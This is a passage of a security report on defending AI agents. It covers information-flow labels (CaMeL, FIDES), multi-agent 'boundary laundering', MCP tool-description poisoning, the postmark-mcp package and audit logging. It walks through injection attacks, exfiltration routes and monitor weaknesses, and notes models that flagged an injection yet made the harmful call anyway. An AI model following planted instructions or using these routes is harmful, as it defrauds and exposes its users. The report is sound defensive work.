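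A better plan would pay the account on file instead of looking for one in the mailbox. Dana's request doesn't mention bank details, so a planner given only the request would be unlikely to include a step that changes them. In that case, the fixed plan alone would defeat the attack.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model work one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. After each tool call, FIDES hides only the parts of the result that are less trusted than what the planner has already read. For example, the planner might see an email's date but only a placeholder for its text. The planner can pass that placeholder to another tool without reading the text.

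Sometimes the planner has to know what the text says. If it opens the placeholder, everything in its context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks sensitive tools from then on. Alternatively, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for example to a yes or no on whether the email requests a change of bank details. The attacker may control the answer, but a yes or no can't contain an account number. FIDES can include the form of an answer in the answer's label, so a policy could accept a yes or no from an untrusted email and still refuse free text.

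So CaMeL's planner has to prepare for every possibility in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES can respond to trusted results as they arrive.

FIDES can guarantee that the agent doesn't copy secret data directly to a place where an outsider can read it, but not that an outsider learns nothing from which actions the agent takes. For example, if an agent writes only to customers who owe money, an outsider who sees that a customer was sent a message can infer the debt. Costa and colleagues chose not to guarantee against such inferences because doing so would forbid nearly any outward action after the agent had read something confidential.

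The choice of policy matters more for Dana. For consequential actions, the paper's formal rule requires that the decision to call a tool and all the arguments be trusted, which would stop the payment to the attacker. But the tests of FIDES used a rule for sending money that checks only the decision. If the planner decided to pay without reading the email and passed on the account number as a placeholder, the payment would go through, so the test results don't show that FIDES stops this attack.

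### How many tasks the defences cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. That result excludes cases the researchers thought AgentDojo misjudged, including text that only changed what the agent told the user, such as praise for a particular destination.

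The checks were expensive, though. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from about 82% for the unprotected agent to 52% for FIDES. Costa and colleagues call this loss modest, but it seems large. Some of it occurred because GPT-4o often confused the placeholders. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

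Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by others have found larger losses, including about 22 percentage points in the *Ajar* tests described earlier. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks, but they didn't run an undefended agent for comparison. At least 17 of the failures were harmless tasks that CaMeL's policies blocked. In the banking setting, the closest to Dana's work, it completed only 6 of 16 tasks.

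CaMeL lowers task completion less when the planner is a stronger model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points with the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests ran with CaMeL's data policies switched off, so these figures exclude any tasks that would fail because a policy blocked a legitimate call.

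### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly studied what happens when one CaMeL agent calls another. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handles this text safely as data, but then includes it in a written request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it adds sending the email to its plan.

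Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that it can happen in any such hierarchy of agents where at least one tool returns untrusted results and the agents can freely use those results in their requests to each other. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's result from entering the instruction channel.

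The tests used a version of AgentDojo with several agents and 949 attack cases for each model and setup. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is small, but the standard attacks weren't designed to exploit the gap between agents. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so they are probably too weak to test current models. The data policies were also turned off, so the results don't cover attacks that put a wrong account number into a payment that was already part of the plan.

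CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any of it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible steps, and a tool called a model checker searches all the paths for any that breaks a rule. The rules can cover the order of events, such as "no payment to a new account until someone has confirmed it". If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and can try again. The method could fully express 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies it was meant to reproduce. The others depended wholly or partly on facts available only at runtime, such as who can currently read a shared file.

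*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. The planner can't see the screen, so its programs have to prepare for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. They averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Even when an agent's plan is fixed, an attacker can influence which branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, so the agent follows its ordinary instructions for dismissing cookie notices and clicks through to the attacker's website. Dana's agent would have the same weakness if its plan included "if the supplier has moved banks, update the record", because the attacker's email could trigger that step.

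The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two other systems. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted influence through both models and ordinary code. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced a tool's sensitive arguments, which is the check needed for Dana's payment.

In May, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental option, which it describes in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and a public report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. If the agent obeys and reads the file, its context is labeled private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

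### Forbidding dangerous combinations

Labels require changes to the agent's software. A simpler approach is to forbid certain combinations of capabilities. In June 2025, Willison named one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the private data to an attacker, so Willison advises removing at least one.

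Meta's Agents Rule of Two, the October 2025 guideline built into the elastic least privilege scheme, extends the third item to any ability to change things, which makes it relevant to fraud as well as data theft. A session with all three properties needs supervision. Applied to some ordinary tasks, the rule gives these results:

| Task | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes things or communicates | Without supervision |
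|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise Dana's mailbox for Dana | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Pay supplier invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Answer customers' questions about their orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Fix a publicly reported bug in private code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Reply to public comments from the company's account | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

The tasks the rule forbids are some of the main reasons for buying an agent. The rule also allows the last task, although a hostile comment could get the agent to publish something defamatory in the company's name. Mailbox summaries are safe only if displaying them can't send data out. If a summary contains an image that loads automatically from the attacker's server when Dana views it, the image's web address can carry private data to that server. The policies that Costa and colleagues tested therefore treat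 untrusted links in outgoing messages as possible leaks.

Labels can make finer distinctions. For the customer service agent, an order's confidentiality label could list the customer as a permitted reader. The agent could then send the order details to that customer and nobody else, without a person checking each reply.

Splitting the work between two sessions, one that reads the invoices and emails and another that makes the payments, may not satisfy the Rule of Two. The account number has to pass between them, and if it arrives as ordinary text, the second session is still exposed to untrusted input. The rule is still a good quick test for a company that can't track labels, because applying it requires only a list of the agent's tools and data sources.

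### Sandboxes, containers and network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files a program can open and which other programs it can start. OpenAI points out that an agent's harness doesn't provide a sandbox by itself. If a hijacked agent writes a script to delete everything it can find, a sandbox limits the damage to the files inside. A sandbox around Dana's agent could stop it from opening a payroll file on the same server, but not from using the payment tool.

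Separate containers, like those in Agyn, keep an attacker who takes over one tool server from reaching the files and passwords of the others. The compromised server can still include misleading text in the results it returns to the model. Containers on the same machine also usually share an operating system kernel, and a flaw in that kernel may let an attacker move from one container to another. Benkovich and Valkov leave stronger separation to the configuration of the machines that run the containers.

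Outbound network limits block connections to any address the company hasn't approved. This stops the simplest kind of theft, in which a hijacked agent uploads files to the attacker's own server.

Data can still leak through an approved destination, because network controls often check the address but not who will be able to read the data there. In Microsoft's example, the agent needs to connect to GitHub to do its work, but the passwords would have appeared in a public GitHub comment. Dana's payment system could also leak data, because a European bank transfer can include a reference of up to 140 characters, which is long enough to hold a password that the recipient could then read.

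Stolen data could also leave through the connection to the model provider. Li and colleagues warn that this connection is encrypted, permitted and used for large amounts of data, so theft is hard to distinguish from normal work with an ordinary network monitor. For instance, an attacker with an account at the same provider might get the agent to upload files using the attacker's key, and a firewall that checks only addresses would let the upload through. A gateway that decrypts the traffic and accepts only the company's own key would block this attack.

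Li and colleagues also observe that sandboxing gives limited protection, since an agent needs files, tools and a network to do its job. Agents can also steal data together, with one copying it to a shared folder and another sending it out. Confidentiality labels could prevent this if they stayed with the file, but ordinary file systems don't keep them.

### Objections to labels

**Labels spread until everything is untrusted.** In tests by Costa and colleagues, the ordinary agent with label checks could no longer use most sensitive tools once it had read a single untrusted message, which explains its low score in banking. Microsoft lists the same problem among the limits of its version. Hiding text behind placeholders helps, as does labelling each field separately, so that an email's date can stay trusted when its body isn't. Costa and colleagues also mention upgrading a document to trusted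 after it passes a prompt-injection detector, but an attacker who fools the detector then gets past the labels too.

Labels can also fail to reach values that untrusted data influenced. Suppose a program sets a payment's priority to "high" if an email contains the word "urgent". The trusted planner wrote the word "high", but the email determined whether the program used it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and that multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw.

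**In some tasks, the agent's next step depends on untrusted text.** Costa and colleagues put about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks in this group. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is hard to distinguish from a prompt injection except that the user asked for it. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL failed because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data.

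A plan can cover foreseeable cases with branches, and FIDES can let the text determine which action the agent takes from a fixed list. Neither helps if the right action wasn't anticipated. The agent then has to stop and ask, or the user has to vouch for the file. Vouching seems reasonable for a file from Dana's manager, but less so for a supplier's email that says how to submit tax forms.

**Someone has to write the labels and policies.** Costa and colleagues covered 27 tools with three general policies, so the number of policies can be small. But each data source needs a label, and in Microsoft's version a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If nobody labelled Dana's mailbox, the attacker's account number would pass as company data. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft has asked users whether to make that change.

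CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing these descriptions a modest one-time job. It may be a larger job for a company with many outside tools, since few MCP tools declare the structure of their output.

**An agent can do harm with trusted data too.** The subscription renewal in OpenAI's example involved no hostile text, so neither an integrity label nor a sandbox that allowed payments would have stopped it.

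Authentic data can still be under an attacker's control. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description, which was untrusted, but showed the amount, which was trusted. The bank can confirm the amount, but whoever made the transaction chose it. The agent judged the transaction suspicious from its size and changed the password, without violating any policy.

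## Trusting the tools: servers, descriptions and updates

The controls described so far limit what an agent can do to the company's systems. The agent also depends on its tools, and outside developers write many of them. Suppose Dana's company adds an MCP server from a small software firm, whose one tool checks whether a supplier's VAT number is valid. The agent will send supplier details to this server, the model will read the tool's description, and the server's answers will affect which invoices the agent pays.

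### Identity, code, description and results

The company may have good reason to trust one part of this arrangement and not another:

| Part | For the VAT checker | Evidence that would support trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The firm that publishes or runs the server | A certificate or a verified publisher name |
| Code | The program that looks up the number | A review of the code, and a hash to show that it hasn't changed since |
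| Description | The text the model uses to work out when and how to call the tool | A person's review of everything the model will receive |
| Results | "Valid", with the supplier's registered name | A comparison with another source |

The Model Context Protocol specification warns that tools amount to "arbitrary code execution" and that descriptions of a tool's behaviour are untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is a sensible default, but it treats each server as wholly trusted or wholly untrusted. Even a reputable firm can ship a compromised library, and a tool that works as described can return text written by a stranger.

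### Five ways a tool can fail

A misleading description contains text that steers the model against the user's interests. The VAT checker's description might tell the agent to include the full invoice with every request. Attackers can hide such text from human reviewers with invisible characters, or put it in the descriptions of individual parameters, according to *MCPThreatHive* (2026). A description can also mislead without hidden instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

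A tool can also change after approval, which security researchers call a rug pull. The server is harmless when the company reviews it, but its operator later alters the code or the description.

A look-alike has the same name as a genuine product, or nearly the same. Names can also clash inside one agent, if two servers offer a tool called "search". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, calls for unique tool names only within each server. It recommends that the harness add a prefix to distinguish tools that share a name, but not a prefix based on the name a server gives itself, since another server may use that name too.

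A dependency is compromised when an attacker has altered a library inside the server. The VAT firm may be honest and not know about it.

Even a trustworthy tool can return malicious content. An attacker could register a company whose official name includes an instruction to the model, and the VAT checker would return that name as registered.

Authenticating the server catches only one of these:

| Failure | What authentication shows | Caught? |
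|---|---|---|
| Misleading description | The text came from the approved server | No |
| Change after approval | It is still the same server | No |
| Look-alike name | The publisher is someone else | Yes, if the company knows who the real publisher is |
| Compromised dependency | The firm's own server is running the code | No |
| Hostile content from an honest tool | The approved server returned it | No |

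### How often misleading descriptions work

A misleading description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool. The harness puts the descriptions of all connected tools into the model's context, so text from the VAT checker can influence how the model uses the mailbox. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that this undermines two of MCP's safeguards, the user's consent before each call and the separation between servers. If the VAT checker's description gets the agent to email an invoice to a stranger, the approval prompt will name the company's own mail tool.

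*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) measures how often such attacks succeed. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli connected agents to an honest server, with tools for handling files and sending web requests, and to a malicious server whose instructions were mostly in its tool descriptions. The user asked for something harmless, and an attack usually counted as a success if the agent made a call containing the attacker's address or a planted secret. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, using 11 popular frameworks for building agents and, for comparison, OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

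Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of about 9,200 valid trials, with large differences between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models did much better than older ones, while Mistral's newer model did worse than its older one. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

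The overall rate includes cases that are not confirmed thefts. A request verifiably reached the attacker's address in only 742 of the 2,113 successes, and it carried the secret in 255 of those. About half of the successes were calls to a tool on the malicious server, which recorded them without sending anything. These cases still matter because a real attacker's tool could have passed the data on.

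The lowest rates may also understate the risk. The attacks came from published techniques, so developers may have trained their models on similar text. Every model also faced identical attacks, and in CAISI's hijacking tests, attacks written for one particular model worked far better than existing ones.

The frameworks added almost no protection. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the twelve setups, and none checked the content of descriptions. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks. AG2's rate was only 4.6%, mainly because it seldom completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

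Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, all of which rejected the reports. LangChain replied that its library passes on what the server provides and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that reviewing the calls should protect against tools that change. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, though it promised clearer documentation.

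Each reply is defensible on its own, and a company with a security team can vet its servers. But together the replies leave the vetting to the company, which may assume that the framework has already done it.

### The postmark-mcp package

A reviewer can look for malicious text in a tool's description, but the best-known malicious tool package of 2025 stole data through its code.

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It had an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. A developer put a copy on npm under the same name, "postmark-mcp". According to Koi Security, the firm that exposed the package, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) says was released on 17 September, added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

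Koi found the package when its automated risk engine flagged suspicious behaviour, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept working. OSV then published a database entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

The number of victims is uncertain. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports more than 1,643 downloads, which doesn't show how many people used the malicious version. Koi extrapolated its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 exposed emails from weekly downloads.

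Some common checks would have caught the theft and others would not:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Verify the publisher | Shows that the package isn't Postmark's |
| Read the tool descriptions | Finds nothing, because the theft was in the code |
| Authorise each tool call | Allows it, because the agent asks for an ordinary email and the package adds the extra recipient afterwards |
| Block unapproved network addresses | Probably allows it, because the copy leaves through the approved email service |
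| Stay on version 1.0.15 | Prevents the theft until someone updates |
| Compare the code before updating | Shows the added line |

Verifying the publisher was the easiest of these checks. Postmark has since said it had nothing to do with the package, but a cautious customer could have asked before installing it. Comparing the code would have been useful in more cases, because it would also have worked if the real Postmark had been compromised. A control at the email service could also have helped by refusing any recipient the agent had not named.

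### What scans of public servers have found

Even servers that aren't malicious often have ordinary security flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes these flaws from attacks on the model but attributes both to poor validation of the data that passes through tools.

The largest scan of live servers is in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each an MCP greeting and counted the 7,973 that replied correctly as live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that one wasn't an MCP server.

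| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

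Using OAuth did not make a server safe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. They tested only servers where they could register a program automatically and complete a login, so the sample may not represent all 2,428 servers.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) went beyond authentication and tested how servers behaved. Padilla confirmed 640 public servers in July 2026 and tested 414, finding 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. If each was on a different server, about 16% of the tested servers had one. The vulnerabilities included database queries that an attacker could rewrite and a tool that they could use to reach a cloud provider's internal systems. Padilla worked alone, and 49 of the 68 reports were still confidential, so other researchers can't yet check most of them.

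Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but many of those used a fixed token or key instead. In the one scan that counted servers with no credential check at all, 106 of 464 (about 23%) let anyone use their tools. Zhou and colleagues found a much higher share, 40.55%, perhaps because the two studies looked for servers in different places.

Missing authentication mainly endangers the server's owner. It can also endanger Dana's company if a stranger can write to a database that the server later reads, because the server may then return the stranger's text to the agent.

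### What the official registry checks

The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, is a public catalogue of servers. It stores each server's name, version and location, while the code stays in a package store such as npm or on the developer's own machines.

The registry mainly checks names. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, only the owner of a GitHub account or internet domain can publish under a name based on it. This would have stopped the postmark-mcp developer from using a name based on Postmark's domain, but not from registering "postmark-mcp" under a personal GitHub account. The check therefore protects only people who read the whole name.

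The MCP Registry does not scan server code, leaving that to package registries and to marketplaces that reuse its data. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but they keep servers with known security vulnerabilities listed.

In Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, the rules for pinning a version vary by package format. An MCPB entry must include a hash of the file. The registry doesn't verify the hash, but the program that installs the package does. Container images can be identified either by a digest, which is a hash of their contents, or by an ordinary version tag. An npm entry gives a version number.

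In April 2026, the working group's plan still had no date for the registry's API to leave preview (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A listing therefore provides some evidence of who published a server but very little that the server is safe.

### Approving a server and keeping it approved

Dana's company could handle the VAT checker like this:

1. **Add it to a private list of approved servers.** Someone confirms the publisher, reviews the code and descriptions, and records which tools the agent may use. The harness connects to nothing else. The official registry accepts only publicly available servers, so the company would keep this list itself.
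2. **Pin the version.** The company records a hash of the package and of every library it depends on, and the installer refuses anything different. Version numbers alone are weaker, because the package's own number can stay the same while one of its libraries changes.
3. **Pin the descriptions.** The harness stores a hash of each tool's name, description and parameters at approval. It computes the hash again whenever it fetches the tool list, and withholds any tool that no longer matches.
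4. **Review new operations.** If the server adds a tool, the agent can't use it until someone approves it.
5. **Run the server in its own container.** It gets only the files, credentials and network addresses that it needs.

Pinning a version also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review updates promptly. Pinning works only for software that the company installs. If the VAT firm runs the server on its own machines, the firm can change the code at any time, and the company can pin only the descriptions. If postmark-mcp had been run this way, its users could not have seen the extra line in its code.

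The current MCP specification doesn't require step 3. A server's tool list may change over time, and the specification's rules for tools don't require descriptions to be signed or pinned. A server that supports change notices should send them, but only to clients that have subscribed, and a malicious server can withhold them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every tool list since July must also include a period for which the harness may reuse it. That period is only a hint about freshness and doesn't commit the server to leaving the tools unchanged.

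The list of tools may legitimately depend on the permissions of whoever requests it. A reviewer who connects with an administrator's token may not see the same tools as Dana's agent, so the reviewer should use the agent's permissions.

Some proposals would have publishers sign their descriptions so that the harness could verify that the VAT firm wrote the text and that nobody altered it in transit. A signature would expose tampering by an intermediary, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a malicious description. Comparing hashes detects any change, whoever made it, but doesn't help if the first description was already malicious.

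Software can help with the first review. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they legitimately mentioned another tool. The scanner missed some attacks written in languages other than English. In the main tests, descriptions with Chinese or German text that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66% of the time. A scanner that reads one description at a time may also miss ShareLock, an attack that spreads its instructions over several descriptions (*Labels Are Not Endpoints*, 2026).

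Step 4 matters because new tools can arrive through a connection the company already trusts. If the VAT checker gained a tool called "update supplier record", the server's identity would not change, and the agent might start using the tool at once. OpenAI advises companies to review new capabilities and updates to integrations, and not to treat a tool connection as permission to use everything it offers.

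A separate container, as in Agyn, limits what a compromised library can reach, but the server's text can still enter the model's context. A company that doesn't fully trust a server but wants to use it could connect it to a separate agent with no access to email or payments.

All five steps would still let through the company name with an instruction in it, because the server, its code and its description are what the company approved. MCP has an optional label for tools that deal with the outside world, and in a March post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as potentially untrusted. The label is only a hint from the server, so the company should decide for itself which tools deserve it. With the VAT checker, the agent usually needs only a yes or no, so a simpler remedy is for the harness to remove the registered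 name before the model reads the result.

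## Monitoring, audit records and revocation

A company that has approved an agent, its tools and its permissions still has to find out what the agent does with them. Continuous verification means checking an agent throughout its work instead of relying on the decision that first gave it access. People use the term for three different activities:

| Activity | When it happens | What it could do about the payment to the attacker |
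|---|---|---|
| Rechecking identity and context | Before each call | Nothing, unless the check includes the account number |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | During the work or soon after | Raise an alert because the account is new |
| Recording evidence | During the work, for use later | Let an investigator trace the account number to the email |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all three. Rechecking is part of authorising each tool call. The other two depend on a good record of what the agent did.

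### A record of one tool call

Suppose Dana's company has no rule about confirmed accounts, and the agent pays 8,400 euros to the account in the attacker's email. A useful record of that call might contain the following:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:11:32 UTC, 4 December 2026 | Gateway |
| Initiating person | Dana | Access token |
| Agent | invoice-agent, with its model and prompt versions | Certificate and attestation |
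| Task | Number 2291, pay the invoices open on Friday morning | Record created when Dana gave the instruction |
| Action and arguments | Submit payment: supplier, invoice number, 8,400 euros, account ending 4471 | Tool call |
| Origin of the account number | Email received on Thursday from outside the company | Harness |
| Decision | Allowed under version 12 of the payment policy, no human approval required | Policy decision point |
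| Effect | Transfer accepted, with the bank's reference number | Payment system |

OpenAI gives a similar list of the minimum a company should collect, and says the company should be able to match these records with its other security logs. According to a summary by API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues also requires the records to include the agent's attestation or risk state at the time of the decision.

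No single system has all this information. A gateway can record the attempted action and the authority behind it, software on the server can record the state of the machine, and the harness can often record the purpose of the action. Evidence of the effect has to come from the payment system, because the harness has only the reply it received. If the connection drops just after the transfer, the harness may record a failure even though the transfer succeeded.

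The origin of the account number is the most useful field for investigating this fraud, because without it the record looks like that of an ordinary payment. The Five Eyes agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. Those logs would probably be enough to find the email.

### Three agents with separate logs

In one scenario from the Five Eyes guidance, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action. Each sees only part of the job and the logs are fragmented, so the organisation can't establish which agent or design choice caused the error.

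Dana's company would have this problem if it divided the work among three agents that kept separate logs:

| Agent | Its log entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Searched the mailbox and returned a supplier's bank details | What the details were for |
| Invoice agent | Received bank details and prepared a payment of 8,400 euros | That the details came from an outside email |
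| Payment agent | Received a payment instruction and submitted it | Whether anybody had confirmed the account |

Every entry describes an agent doing its job. An investigator could match the entries by time, but that becomes guesswork if the agents are handling twenty invoices at once. Rerunning the task may not help either, because an agent can act differently on the same prompt.

The agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents. Each entry needs the task number and a reference to the call that led to that exchange, so that the investigator can trace the account number from the payment agent back to the email.

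A unified log can still miss what happens inside a tool. The malicious postmark-mcp package added a hidden recipient after the agent had asked for an ordinary email. The agent's log would have shown one recipient, but the email service's records would have shown the second. The agencies therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

Tracing the number also doesn't settle who was responsible. The mail agent passed on a false number, the invoice agent accepted it, and the company had no rule requiring confirmation. The agencies advise organisations to clearly assign responsibility for such errors.

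### Making changes to the record detectable

A log is weak evidence if an attacker or a dishonest administrator can edit it. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable by including the hash of each record in the calculation for the next. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are three records and H is the hash function, then:

h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

Suppose r₂ records the payment to the attacker, and someone later replaces the account number with the supplier's real one. The recomputed h₂ no longer matches the stored one. To hide the change, an intruder would have to replace h₂, h₃ and every later hash.

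An intruder who alters the records can recompute a long hash chain in seconds, so the logging system should also sign the records with a key that the intruder can't reach. Someone outside the company can keep a copy of a recent hash. If the company's administrator rewrites the chain and signs it again, the new version won't match that copy.

Cutting records off the end is harder to detect, because the shorter chain is still valid. A checker has to know the latest hash or how many records to expect. The chain also can't correct a record that was false when the system wrote it.

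### Five Primitives

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a system that combines a chained log with a check before each action. They work for Aurite AI, which develops it. They argue that a company has to answer five questions about an agent, and that an answer to one can't replace an answer to another:

| Primitive | Question | Status in August 2026 |
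|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Does the company know that the agent exists? | Partly running |
| Identity | What is the agent, provably? | Running |
| Governance | May it take this action? | Running |
| Attestation | What happened, in a form that an outsider can check? | Running |
| Supply chain | What is the agent made of, and has that changed? | Separate tool, not connected to the checks |

(They use "attestation" for a signed record of decisions, not for evidence of what software is running.)

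Discovery comes first because the other checks work only on agents that take part in them. An employee could start an agent that never asks the system for permission, and the system's identity checks and log would contain no trace of it. Oswal and Cadeddu propose to find such agents by comparing sources such as code, deployment records and issued credentials. A running program with a credential but no matching code would be suspicious. They have built the code-scanning part, but nothing in the running system uses it yet.

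The part of discovery that does run handles actions nobody has defined. The system refuses these actions and shows an administrator that an agent attempted them. It keeps one entry per action type, because an agent may repeat a refused call many times and fill the log. The entry includes the names of the call's parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to store.

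For defined actions, the system writes each decision to a signed hash chain. A customer can export the records and check them with a separate program, without relying on Aurite's systems. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could alter past records, and that only someone with an earlier export could prove it.

In this design, each hash depends on the one before, so requests have to queue if the system signs every record before answering. Signing a little later is faster, but leaves a short period in which someone could alter a record undetected. If the checking service goes down, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Oswal and Cadeddu think checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the agent has a few fixed actions, it works within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will need proof. Dana's company might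 meet the first two conditions, but its bank or insurer could well ask for proof after a fraud.

The paper reports no measured results from its few private pilots. Its most useful finding may be that a component meant to verify records checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. A working verifier that found no problems would have given the same report. A company can guard against this by regularly altering a test record and confirming that the verifier raises an alarm.

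### What counts as normal for an agent

A behavioural baseline describes what an account usually does, such as how many payments it makes and when. Monitoring software raises an alert when the account's behaviour departs from the baseline. The Five Eyes agencies recommend using baselines or fixed rules to trigger alerts or pause an agent.

A baseline of normal behaviour works well for a payroll program that runs the same steps every month. An agent may choose different steps for the same job, and its behaviour can also change when the company adds a tool or the provider updates the model. These ordinary changes cause alerts if the baseline is narrow, and widening it to allow them may also let an attack go undetected.

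*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) observes that false alarms are rarely random and arise when legitimate work resembles an attack. Dana's agent might trigger one when the company takes over another firm and imports hundreds of new suppliers in a day.

Behaviour may not even show whether an agent is involved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested ways to find agents that employees run without permission. In one test, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of network connections. The only difference was the remote service they connected to, which for the agent was a language model. A rule based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. After finding an agent, the company still has to check whether anyone authorised it, which its behaviour doesn't show.

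Detection also depends on what the baseline measures. The payment to the attacker is normal for the agent, which pays this supplier on most Fridays, but unusual for the supplier, whose invoices have always been paid into a different bank account.

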